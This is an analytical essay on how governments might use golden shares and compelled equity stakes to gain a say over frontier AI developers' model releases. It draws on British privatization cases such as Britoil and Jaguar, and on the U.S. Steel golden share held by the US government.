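# Golden shares and compelled equity stakes as ways to bring every domestic AI developer under a public owner

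## What a public owner lacks when it owns only some developers

A golden share is a special share, usually with little or no claim on profits, that lets its holder veto specified company decisions. A compelled stake is a block of ordinary shares that the law requires a company to give the state. Governments have used instruments like these for decades in energy, mining and telecommunications. By 2026 American politicians and executives were discussing public shareholdings in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

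Most of that discussion concerns money. President Trump looks at AI stakes with "a dealmaker's eye for profit", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presents a public holding as a way for ordinary people to share in AI's earnings. But a public owner (a government, or a fund acting for the public, that holds shares or special rights in companies) might want a say in what developers do, especially in whether they release a model that could cause serious harm. It would have that say only in companies where it holds shares or rights.

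Suppose a fund owns part of two developers, A and B, with enough rights to delay a release. Both have a new model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The fund makes both wait six months while testers work out what safeguards the models need. Two months into the wait, a third developer, C, in which the fund owns nothing, releases a similar model. Anyone who wants the dangerous capability can now get it from C, so the public has gained two months instead of six, and A and B lose customers during the other four. The fund loses money too, because its shares in A and B fall. Next time, the boards of A and B and the fund's managers will have a good argument against waiting.

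A public owner's coverage gap is the set of frontier developers in which it has no ownership rights, which for this fund is C. How much the gap matters depends mostly on how far behind C is. Delaying a release protects the public for the length of the delay or until the nearest unowned developer catches up, whichever is shorter. If C were two years behind, the fund could mostly ignore it. Keeping two of the three models off the market still helps after C releases its own if the danger grows with the number of people using such models, but it helps only until C is ready if a single release is enough to cause the harm.

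Some developers apply the reasoning in the A, B, C case to themselves, taking A's position. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it gives the company a reason to carry on. The company also concedes that the situation has not yet arisen.

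Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as one in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stop. Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, called for the labs to coordinate on slowing down. A public owner with rights in every domestic developer could in principle coordinate them by giving them all the same order at the same time, but it could not do this abroad. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers also fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would let China take the lead, and no American share law would give Washington a say in a Chinese company.

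### The American developers

Five companies or groups make up the usual list at the end of 2026.

- OpenAI is an independent company. It does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.
- Anthropic is independent too. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026.
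- Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, the parent company of Google.
- Meta develops its models inside the group that also runs Facebook and Instagram.
- xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which bought it earlier in 2026 and went public in June.

"Independent" here means only that the company has no parent. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus included plans to sell shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so one developer on the list may own part of another.

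A public owner that takes shares in a company gets a stake in all its businesses, even if only one of them develops AI. Five per cent of Anthropic is a stake in an AI developer, while five per cent of Alphabet is mostly a stake in search, advertising and cloud computing, with an AI laboratory included. SpaceX may soon become an even harder case. Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) reports that SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, have each set up a committee to consider a merger.

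The list of developers also changes. Anthropic exists because a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021, and WGCU describes the two companies as neck and neck since Claude came out in 2023. A fund that had bought into OpenAI in 2020, when it looked like the company to own, would have had no stake in what became OpenAI's closest rival. So even an owner with a stake in every developer can lose full coverage when a few dozen employees resign to start a new one.

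The US government currently lacks stakes in nearly all domestic AI developers. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the second Trump administration's equity deals, counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken or sought equity. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gives six examples: a steelmaker, two chipmakers and three companies in minerals and rare earths. None of the six trains frontier models. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 15 of the 41 deals as closed, four as partly closed and 22 as only announced. Even a closed deal may leave the government with a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump had told *TIME* magazine he "might" take stakes in the two developers.

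A developer can set aside shares for public benefit without giving the public any control. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The money may well do public good, but Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so nobody outside the company gains any say over the company through it.

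### What a share can carry

A share in a company carries several separate rights, and the company's charter or a contract with a particular shareholder can allocate them in very different combinations. The table compares a plain golden share with an ordinary 5% holding.

| Right | What the holder gets | Plain golden share | 5% of the ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on profits | Dividends, and part of the price if someone buys the company | Little or nothing | 5% |
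| Votes | A say in electing directors and approving mergers | Usually none | About 5%, less where founders' shares carry extra votes |
| Board appointments | A director who reads the board's papers and votes on its decisions | Only if the charter adds one | None by right |
| Veto | Power to stop the decisions on a list | Yes, whatever other shareholders want | None |
| Information | Facts that the company does not publish | Whatever the charter grants | Little beyond the published accounts |

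Golden shares and equity stakes are close to opposites, and the American government holds both kinds. It obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm. SAN says the deal "wasn't equity" but lets the government veto plant closures and other important corporate moves. In the chipmaker Intel, the government has billions of dollars at stake but very little formal power. It owns just under a tenth of the common stock, which makes it the largest shareholder, but it has no seat on the board, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes.

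If the six-month wait the fund wants would cost A $10 billion in value, the holder of a golden share that covers model releases could order the delay and lose nothing. A shareholder with 5% would lose $500 million, and could not order the delay anyway. Management decides when to release a model, overseen by the board, and shareholders do not vote on it. A small shareholder who dislikes the decision can sell, complain, or try to persuade the holders of the other 95% to replace the directors. The example of A, B and C assumed that the fund could make A and B wait, but many stakes would not give it that power.

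The 5% holding may even make the government less willing to limit a release. When OpenAI's talks with the administration about a 5% stake became public, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observed that such a stake would give the government a vested interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The government might be able to hold up a release through regulation without owning any shares, but the stake would give it a financial reason not to.

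Golden shares have their own limits. The holder can veto only the kinds of decisions listed in advance, and a list written for a steelmaker is no use against a model release. The holder also cannot order a developer to run more safety tests, although it can refuse consent until the developer has run them, which may have the same effect. And a holder that first learns of a release from the newspapers is too late to veto it, so the bottom row of the table matters more than it looks.

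Many writers on public stakes in AI want to trim the rights in the right-hand column further. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that a ring-fenced public fund hold any such shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and with either no board seats or independent directors who have a narrow financial mandate. He wants safety rules to come from general laws that independent regulators and courts enforce. He worries that a state that owns part of a developer will go easy on it or use its shares to decide what the models may say. These worries are serious, but his proposal is close to a passive stake, a shareholding whose owner has agreed not to use its votes independently or sit on the board. A fund with passive stakes in all five developers would have no coverage gap on paper, but it could not delay anything.

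### Three routes to a stake

A state can come to hold these rights in three ways.

A government that sells a company it owns outright can keep special rights over it by writing a special share into the charter and selling everything except that share. The buyers know the terms before they pay, so nobody loses anything they already had. The American AI developers began as private companies, so Washington has no such rights to keep. It would have to nationalize a developer first and then sell it. Asked about nationalizing the frontier labs in the same *TIME* interview, Trump gave a categorical no, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

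The state can bargain for a stake, which means that a company grants it shares or special rights in exchange for money, a permit or goodwill. Intel gave shares in exchange for federal funds, and Axios points out that the government has often taken its stakes in return for money that originally came with no ownership conditions. The early talks with AI companies also centred on firms giving up shares voluntarily, NOTUS reports. But bargaining reaches only companies that want something from the state and think the terms fair. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about government ownership. In November Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from investors, counting the private placements, and a company that can do that has little need of a federal grant. Bargaining is also least likely to reach the developer most determined to release early,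 which has the most to lose by granting a veto over releases. Kalash gives the best reason to think that bargaining might reach further, which is that a small share of equity may cost a company with an enormous valuation less than punitive regulation or an antitrust case. If all developers came to fear those outcomes, they might all sign.

The state can also take the rights by law, through a compelled stake or a share levy, which is a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares instead of cash. A bill now before Congress would claim 50% of the major AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that every American developer put 5% into a public fund, though SAN notes that even this would probably need an act of Congress. None of his rivals has said whether it would join. A law is the only one of the three routes that doesn't need C's consent, but it works only if its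 definition covers C and C stays in the country.

### Four tests

Whether any of these routes would work depends on which developers it covers, what it lets the owner decide, whether courts would uphold it and how much it costs.

The first test of an arrangement is its reach, meaning which developers it covers. One that takes in four developers out of five may achieve very little if the fifth is close behind, so which developers are missing matters more than how many are covered. The second test is how much the owner can decide, and an arrangement can pass either test while failing the other. The U.S. Steel golden share, for example, gives real power over one company, while a non-voting 5% stake in every developer would cover them all but give the owner no power.

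Courts are likely to treat stakes acquired by agreement differently from stakes compelled by law. A company that signed a deal is poorly placed to challenge it later, although others may object. Cato calls the administration's equity operation "legally dubious", partly because it went ahead without Congress. The defence bill before the Senate would give the Pentagon express authority to buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, not in AI developers. A company forced by law to give up shares can argue that the law is a taking of private property, for which the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation.

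Compensation would be expensive, and so would buying stakes. Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so 5% of it would cost about $75 billion. SAN gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, so 5% would cost nearly $43 billion. Together, these two small stakes would cost about $118 billion, while the federal government had committed roughly $10 billion to all its equity stakes by February 2026, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies report cited by CBS News.

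Public ownership also has drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams, because it can favour the companies it has invested in over their competitors. Covering every developer would ease this problem, since the government would have a stake in all of them. But it would add to Kalash's worry, because a government that earned money from the whole industry would have less reason to restrain any of it.

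## Golden shares in British privatizations

Margaret Thatcher's government sold most of Britain's state-owned industries in the 1980s, and in many of the sales it kept a golden share, which ministers called a "special share". Ministers said the share would keep defence companies under British control permanently and protect companies new to the private sector from takeover for a few years while their managers adjusted. In December 1987 a junior Treasury minister took the blunter view that the government could overcome only one popular prejudice at a time, and that voters who had just accepted privatization might not accept foreign owners as well. His view is recorded in a Treasury file that opens with Leahy's *BP Sale* (1987), a memo about investors' bounced cheques. The file also covers how ministers handled the first serious test of a golden share.

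### How the share works

A government that owns all of a company can write its articles of association (the company's constitution) however it likes, and the articles bind everyone who buys shares later. Before the sale, the government creates a separate class of shares with only one share in it, which has a face value of £1, and issues that share to a minister. It also writes into the articles the restrictions it wants to outlast the sale, such as a ban on anyone holding more than 15% of the ordinary shares.

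Those restrictions would not last long on their own, because shareholders can normally amend a British company's articles with 75% of the votes. So the articles also declare that changing certain clauses, or taking certain other steps, counts as a variation of the special share's rights. Company law doesn't let a company vary the rights of a class of shares without that class's consent, which protects smaller groups of investors from the majority. The minister holds the only special share, so these changes need the minister's written consent, however many votes the other shareholders have. The articles of the engine maker Rolls-Royce, as amended to 2022, still have a clause on the special share, followed by one on the variation of rights (Rolls-Royce (2022)).

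A Treasury minister described the usual contents to Parliament in December 1996, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of debates.

- No person, or group acting together, may hold more than 15% of the shares. The board can cancel the votes on anything above the limit.
- The minister can have the company redeem the share at any time for its face value, usually £1. Some shares also have an expiry date.
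- Shareholders cannot change these clauses unless the minister agrees in writing.
- Some shares, mainly in companies important to defence or security, add rules on the nationality of directors and chief executives, on total foreign ownership and on the disposal of major assets.

Articles of this kind usually also cover winding up. The holder gets its £1 back before the other shareholders receive anything, and those shareholders may need the holder's consent to dissolve the company.

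The standard share carries no vote at general meetings, and the minister told Parliament that it gave the government no power to interfere in the day-to-day running of the business. The holder usually does nothing. The 15% limit applies automatically, and the minister's opinion matters only when someone wants it lifted.

### Britoil

Britoil, a North Sea oil producer based in Glasgow, had a less typical golden share. Nigel Lawson designed it in 1982 as energy secretary, and he was Chancellor of the Exchequer by the time BP tried to take over the company in 1987. The share gained votes when somebody tried to take control of Britoil, but it did not stop anyone from buying the company's ordinary shares.

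Article 71 set two triggers for the special share's extra votes. If the holder had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was seeking control of the board, it had to notify the company, and from then on the special share could outvote everyone else on the appointment or removal of directors. If someone bid for or controlled more than half of the ordinary votes, the special share could outvote everyone else on every resolution. Under the formula in the articles, if the government held G ordinary votes and other people held N, the special share carried N − G + 1 votes, so the government always won by one. Britoil had about 504 million ordinary shares, so if the government held none of them, its £1 share carried one more vote than all of them combined.

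BP, Britain's largest company, bought 14.9% of Britoil on 8 December 1987 at 300p a share, compared with a market price of 187p the day before. Britoil's board disliked BP and turned to Atlantic Richfield (Arco), an American oil company, which would swap oil and gas assets for shares and end up with no more than 49.9%. This was just below the level at which the special share would outvote all other shares on every matter. D. J. L. Moore, a Treasury official, immediately understood the reason for the figure, but he noted that a 49% shareholder could appoint the directors in practice, so the special share's trigger for control of the board ought to apply.

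The government could have used its special share in Britoil to block every bidder. It also considered accepting any bidder that agreed to put Britoil's headquarters in Scotland, but the Treasury's lawyer, J. L. Wheldon, advised against this. Investors knew about the special share when they bought, she argued, and should expect the government to vote it for its own reasons. But they had no reason to expect a condition about headquarters, and she thought a court would take seriously a claim that it was unfair to them. The condition might also breach European law, because a German company would find it harder to meet than an English one. Her advice suggests that a golden share is easier to defend legally as a plain veto than as a way of extracting terms, although the government ended up extracting terms anyway.

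On 17 December ministers agreed to resist both companies but to keep the option of changing their minds. The next day BP offered 450p a share, which valued Britoil at about £2.27 billion, and the Treasury announced that "in present circumstances" it would use its golden share to stop any bidder from gaining control of the board. The threat was serious because, as Lawson reminded the Commons in January (Hansard 1988), Britoil's articles let the directors run the business to the exclusion of the shareholders, so whoever controlled the board controlled the company.

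BP went ahead anyway. Its offer depended on getting more than half of the votes, not counting any that the special share might acquire, so it was prepared to own a company whose directors the Treasury could choose. Moore had predicted that in such a standoff either the bidder would retreat or the government would have to give up the share. By 1 February 1988 Arco had agreed to sell BP its 24% stake, which would take BP to nearly 54%. Lawson now told the Commons that the share had only been meant to prevent an *unacceptable* change of control, and that talks would settle whether BP was acceptable (Hansard (1988)). He had used that word in 1982, but his critics remembered that he had also said then that the share would protect Britoil's independence.

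The settlement came on 23 February, when BP already owned about 80% of Britoil. Hansard (1988) sets out its terms. BP would try to raise the recoverable reserves in Britoil's fields by at least 5%. It planned to spend between £300 million and £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million for the two companies in 1988. Glasgow would become the headquarters for their combined British exploration and production, and the takeover would not reduce their total workforce in Aberdeen and Glasgow. BP would choose Britoil's chief executive and executive directors, but the government would have a say in choosing the chairman and most of the other non-executives. The government would not use the share as long as BP kept these commitments.

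John Smith, for the Labour opposition, called this a "pathetic exercise in window dressing". Tam Dalyell, another Labour MP, pointed out that BP had said only what it "expects" to do about university research. When a third Labour MP asked what would happen if BP broke its promises, Lawson answered that the government could use the special share to sack the whole board. The government had threatened to keep BP off Britoil's board, but it settled for promises about how BP would run the company and kept the threat in reserve.

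BP's record on those promises was mixed. A Commons committee found that BP had complied with the letter of its assurance on jobs, but the committee was not convinced that BP had acted fully in its spirit, according to McGregor, a parliamentary correspondent for *The Herald* of Glasgow. BP had announced 970 redundancies in Aberdeen and Glasgow, and unions said that local staff were making way for people transferred from London. The assurance covered only the total number of employees, so BP could do this without breaking it. The government instead pointed to a 24.5% increase in the reserves of Britoil's producing fields and a net gain of just over 500 jobs. It also cited 87 wells planned for 1990, of which BP would operate only 39.

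The committee wanted the government to keep the share for the time being, but ministers redeemed it in July 1990 (Hansard, 1990). This left them with no means of enforcing anything further. Labour's energy spokesman asked whether they had considered selling the share to BP instead, and the energy secretary replied that only a minister or the Treasury's solicitor could hold it (Hansard, 1990).

### Jaguar

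The car maker Jaguar had a golden share with the standard 15% limit. The government issued it at privatization in August 1984 to protect Jaguar from unwelcome bids in its "formative years", and it was to lapse on 31 December 1990 (Hansard (1986)). By the autumn of 1989, General Motors and Ford were both building up holdings in Jaguar, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*.

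On 31 October Nicholas Ridley, the trade and industry secretary, told the Commons that he would consent to removing the limit if 75% of Jaguar's shareholders voted for it. He had informed Jaguar's management but not consulted it. According to Hansard's *Jaguar plc*, the chairman, Sir John Egan, heard the news at 11.45 that morning, less than four hours before Ridley spoke. Within days Ford had agreed to buy the whole company. Prokesch (1989), in *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion*, reported that Egan would have preferred General Motors, which wanted a large stake but not a takeover.

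Ridley waived the share without making threats or getting anything in return. Labour's Bryan Gould asked why he had not bargained for assurances first, as Lawson had with BP. Ridley replied that the company's future was a matter for its board and shareholders, and that he would soon have no leverage over a bidder because the share was due to expire at the end of the next year (Hansard 1989). His point about the expiry is fair, since a company that can wait 14 months for a restriction to end has little reason to promise much.

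Ridley also said that Jaguar's golden share had never given the government control over factories, research or new models, and that using it to get that control would be wrong. Britoil's share hadn't given the government control over exploration budgets either, but 20 months earlier Lawson had used it to get a commitment on them. The outcomes differed largely because Lawson wanted promises and Ridley wanted the market to decide. A golden share allows a minister to intervene, but it doesn't prevent a minister who dislikes intervening from giving it up.

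### The defence companies and Royal Mail

During the Britoil bid, Lawson told Thatcher that he was inclined to keep the golden shares in strategically important companies such as Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace indefinitely, and to put time limits on the others. The government still holds golden shares in Rolls-Royce and in BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor. British Aerospace first asked the government to raise its limit on foreign shareholdings in 1985, and Ridley raised it for both companies in August 1989, following agreement with the European Commission (Hansard (1989)). European law has since constrained golden shares more directly, through the ruling against the one in the airport operator BAA.

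The government usually took a golden share when it privatized a company, but it privatized Royal Mail in the 2010s without one. It obtained one in December 2024, when it no longer owned any of the company. Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský's EP Group wanted to buy Royal Mail's parent, International Distribution Services, for £3.6 billion, and needed approval under national security law, as ABC News reported in *UK government approves $4.6-billion takeover of Royal Mail by a Czech billionaire*. EP Group agreed to issue the share as part of the deal, which it completed in 2025.

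The golden share in Royal Mail gives the government little power. A minister told the Commons that, except in very limited circumstances, Royal Mail cannot move its headquarters or tax residence abroad without the government's permission, and that this restriction is permanent and would survive any later sale (Parallel Parliament, 2024). ABC News reported that the share also covered changes of ownership, but the minister did not mention this, and Royal Mail's *IDS acquisition update* (2024) lists the restrictions on a change of control separately, among EP Group's undertakings.

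Those undertakings are contractual promises that contain most of what the government wanted from EP Group. They cover the nationwide letter service, the Royal Mail name, the company's finances and its relations with unions. Most last five years, according to Warwick Business School, although those on the letter service and the name now run until Royal Mail changes owners. As with Britoil, the state got promises about conduct from a buyer that needed its consent.

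### How many shares, and with what effect

A list of the government's golden shares given to Parliament in December 1987 (Hansard, *Golden Shares*) named 12 companies, and a later list (Hansard, 1996) named 19. Eight companies appear on both. The four that dropped out were Britoil, Jaguar, Enterprise Oil (whose share had an expiry date at the end of 1988) and Amersham International (whose share ministers had already marked for early redemption). Seven of the 11 newcomers were electricity companies.

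Some shares were issued and expired between those two lists. Hansard (1995) gives 31 March 1995 as the expiry date for the shares in Eastern Electricity and East Midlands Electricity, and neither company was on the list the following year. For shares like these, the important decision was which expiry date to set at privatization, because the protection would end on that date if ministers did nothing.

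The number of times ministers exercised a golden share understates its influence, because bidders it deterred left no record. Arco's 49.9% stake is a rare visible example of that influence, since the deal was drafted around the share before anyone had voted it. Britoil stayed independent for five years after its sale, but nobody can say how much Article 71 contributed to that.

The effect on a company's value is just as hard to isolate. In theory a golden share should lower the price of the ordinary shares, because investors pay partly for the chance of a generous bid. Britoil seems to fit this theory, since it traded at 187p before BP's move, when the bank Chase Manhattan valued it at between 300p and 350p. But Department of Energy officials thought that most independent oil companies were trading below the value of their assets at the time, and blamed the depressed stock market, which had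 crashed in October. The government's threat also didn't stop BP from paying well over twice the old price.

### A company the state did not create

The British government had no golden share in BP, although it had one in Britoil, the much smaller company that BP took over. The government first bought into BP in 1914 and sold its remaining holding in October 1987, just before BP bid for Britoil. Within two months, the Kuwait Investment Office, an arm of a foreign government, had bought more than 15% of BP. When an MP later asked why the government hadn't taken a special share when it sold, Norman Lamont, a Treasury minister, replied that this would not have been appropriate, since BP was a longstanding company that had "always been in the private sector" (Hansard (1988)). The government had to use competition law instead, and accepted a Monopolies and Mergers Commission recommendation that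 the Kuwaitis cut their holding to 9.9%.

A golden share would be harder to obtain in the five American frontier developers than in BP, because the US government never owned any of them. Unless Congress passed a law, the government would need the consent of whoever controls each company. Where a founder's shares carry extra votes, the founder alone might be able to refuse.

A government can still get a golden share in a private company when someone needs its permission for a deal, as Britain did with Royal Mail and the United States did with U.S. Steel. If SpaceX and Tesla decide to merge and need federal approval, the U.S. government could ask for a golden share in the company that owns xAI. The other four developers would have no reason to accept the same terms.

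## The US Steel golden share

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered to buy U.S. Steel for $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. The American government had no ownership rights in U.S. Steel at the time. By June 2025 the president held a share that let him veto the closure of its plants. The government had paid nothing for the share, which the president could demand because the buyer was foreign.

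### How the government got the share

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses for threats to national security. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the committee can attach conditions to a deal, usually in a confidential national security agreement with the companies. The president can block the deal.

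The committee decided that Nippon's offer posed a threat but could not agree on how to respond, and President Biden prohibited the takeover on 3 January 2025. The companies challenged him in court and lobbied his successor. Trump ordered a new review in April, and on 13 June he rewrote Biden's prohibition instead of lifting it. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, still prohibits the takeover unless the companies sign a national security agreement in line with a draft the government sent them that day, and keep to it afterwards. They signed, and Nippon completed the purchase on 18 June for nearly $15 billion.

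The golden share was a term of that agreement. The agreement is secret, but U.S. Steel published a summary of the government's rights and filed its new charter with the securities regulator.

The companies had a lot to lose by refusing. U.S. Steel's shareholders had voted for the sale by a large majority, and its management said it needed the deal to keep its operations going. Even before Trump became involved, the companies had offered the government significant authority over U.S. Steel, according to a Reuters report carried by The Sun. Nippon was buying all the ordinary shares, so once it accepted the terms, there would be no outside shareholders left to sue over what the vetoes might cost them.

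### What the share allows

The government holds one share of Class G preferred stock (the G is for "gold"). It cannot sell or transfer the share, which carries no economic benefit, according to media reports cited by the law firm Cravath.

The table combines the terms in the June 2025 charter with the company's list. The charter terms come from the summary in Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), and the company's list comes from *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025), which reproduces it.

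| Decision that needs written consent | End date |
|---|---|
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | None given |
| Closing, idling or selling production sites | 2035 |
| The same at Granite City Works in Illinois | 2027 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 2030 |
| Reducing or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment | None given, but the money is due by the end of 2028 |
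| Moving production or jobs out of the United States | None given |
| Buying significant American competitors | None given |

The golden share's most valuable power, which lets the government block plant closures, expires after 2035, although Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the share "perpetual". The government will still be able to keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh after that date.

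The charter names Trump personally. While he is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it needs consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but the charter's wording, quoted by Spotlight PA (2025), mentions no other president. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to serve on CFIUS, told CNBC that Trump's direct role was unprecedented but arguably a matter of appearances, since both departments work for the president anyway. The head of the steelworkers' union was more worried, describing "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

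The government also appoints one independent director and approves two others, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), which calls a direct right of appointment "extremely rare". One director cannot outvote the rest of the board, which had seven members in July 2025, but can warn the government early. Trump did not appoint the director until November, five months after the takeover, in the same letter that named his designee (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

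The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that, under the charter, anything the company does without the required consent is void from the start. This is a strong remedy against a merger or the sale of a plant, which exist only as legal acts, but a weaker one against physical acts, because a furnace stays cold even if the decision to shut it down was void. The government would have to ask a court to order a restart or rely on Trump's order, which permits the takeover only while the companies comply with the agreement. A breach could in principle prohibit the whole takeover again, but unwinding a $15 billion merger over one mill would be drastic, and a company might reasonably doubt that any president would do it. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, writing for the Atlantic Council, judged the government's enforcement options "relatively weak".

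### Granite City

The government first used its new position within three months. The Granite City plant had made no steel since 2023, but it still had 800 workers and received steel slabs from elsewhere. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the workers that it would stop operations in November but keep paying them, according to Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Lutnick warned David Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive, that the administration would not allow the plan. AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025) reports that the company reversed its decision on 19 September and promised to supply the plant with slabs "indefinitely".

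Trump claimed that this counted as a veto. Burritt denied it in January 2026, saying the company had just restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because demand had risen (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In April he told Semafor that the share had not changed the company's strategy (*US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off*, 2026). When asked in June whether the government had exercised the share during its first year, Lutnick answered "a little bit" and described the approach as "noses in, fingers out" (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

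These accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. The charter requires the company to obtain written consent, and there is no public sign that U.S. Steel ever asked for it, so Trump may have had no formal request to refuse. A phone call from someone who could have blocked the plan was enough. Burritt conceded in the same January interview that the company would need approval to close a plant. He has an obvious reason to play down the government's influence, and Trump has a reason to play it up.

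The episode is decent evidence that a veto on closures can work without a lawsuit, but closures are about the easiest decisions to veto. A company can't close a steel mill secretly, because it has to tell hundreds of workers, who tell their union and the press. The government apparently had no director on the board at the time and still learned of the plan about two months before the shutdown. It is also fairly clear whether a plant is operating, and to reverse the decision the company only had to keep sending slabs. None of this holds for an AI model. A developer can release one in an afternoon, it may be unclear whether an updated version counts as a new release, and once the developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

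Granite City was also a low-cost test of the golden share. Demand for steel recovered within months, and Burritt called Trump's steel tariffs a "game changer" for the company. The government has not yet had to keep a plant open through a long slump, when Nippon would lose money every month.

The union had opposed the takeover because it feared that Nippon would move work to nonunion plants, and the golden share doesn't prevent this as long as the work stays in the United States, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to close a unionized mill, but not to reduce the amount of work done there.

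The same article describes the union's negotiations in the summer of 2026 for new contracts with both U.S. Steel and its American competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, in which the government has no golden share. Labour scholars told Bloomberg Law, which first published the article, that the protections in U.S. Steel's charter could help the union win similar ones from Cleveland-Cliffs, because when one company settles, the other usually accepts similar terms to avoid being the only one on strike. If they are right, a golden share in one company can influence another without any legal power over it. But this influence depends on a union that bargains with both companies, and the frontier AI developers have no such union.

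### The legal argument

The fullest legal defence of the share is a *Harvard Law Review* article, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. It starts from the wording of section 721. The president must find that a deal threatens national security, but he has wide freedom to decide what counts as a threat, and Congress barred courts from reviewing his finding. Courts can review the terms of a national security agreement, which must resolve the concern the deal raises. But since the executive branch defines that concern, it can usually show that the terms resolve it.

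The remaining objections are constitutional. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the only binding decision on the limits of section 721, a federal appeals court held that a company must receive notice, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. The *Harvard Law Review* article finds no sign that the government denied U.S. Steel any of these protections, and no term in the golden share that infringes a constitutional right the Supreme Court has extended to corporations. The companies are best placed to sue, but they have little reason to because they consented to the arrangement.

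The article also argues that the share is more flexible than an ordinary national security agreement. Such an agreement sets fixed rules, such as a ban on closing a plant, while a veto lets the company argue later that circumstances have changed. Lutnick defends the share more bluntly, saying that a company naturally tries to maximize profit and that the share makes it weigh the government's "mission" of more steel and more jobs for American steelworkers.

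Most critics worry about what the government could do with the precedent, and don't claim that a court would strike the share down. Cooley and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, point out that CFIUS could itself demand golden shares in future deals, because nothing reserves that power for the president. They warn that it could "effectively nationalize" any American business with a conceivable link to national or economic security. Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official, told Reuters that the United States would protest if Beijing demanded a golden share before approving an American investment in China. The Council on Foreign Relations published a sharper objection, that some of the conditions had nothing to do with national security. The condition about the company's name, for example, has no obvious bearing on the country's defences.

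The critics are right that the law contains few limits. The article largely supports this point, since its case for the share's legality rests on how little courts can review. The article concludes that golden shares may only rarely be the right solution. A veto won't fix a deal that is too dangerous, and the prospect of a permanent government veto may deter the buyer when a deal poses little danger.

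### Which AI developers the committee could reach

No foreign company is trying to buy a frontier developer outright. Anthropic would cost about 100 times what Nippon paid for U.S. Steel, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta could use their extra votes to refuse a buyer. The committee would therefore have no frontier developer's case to review if it could act only on takeovers.

Since 2018 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has been able to review some minority investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, and these companies probably include the frontier developers. A minority investment falls under review if it gives a foreign investor a seat or an observer on the board, access to non-public technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology. Buying shares on a stock exchange doesn't give the investor any of these.

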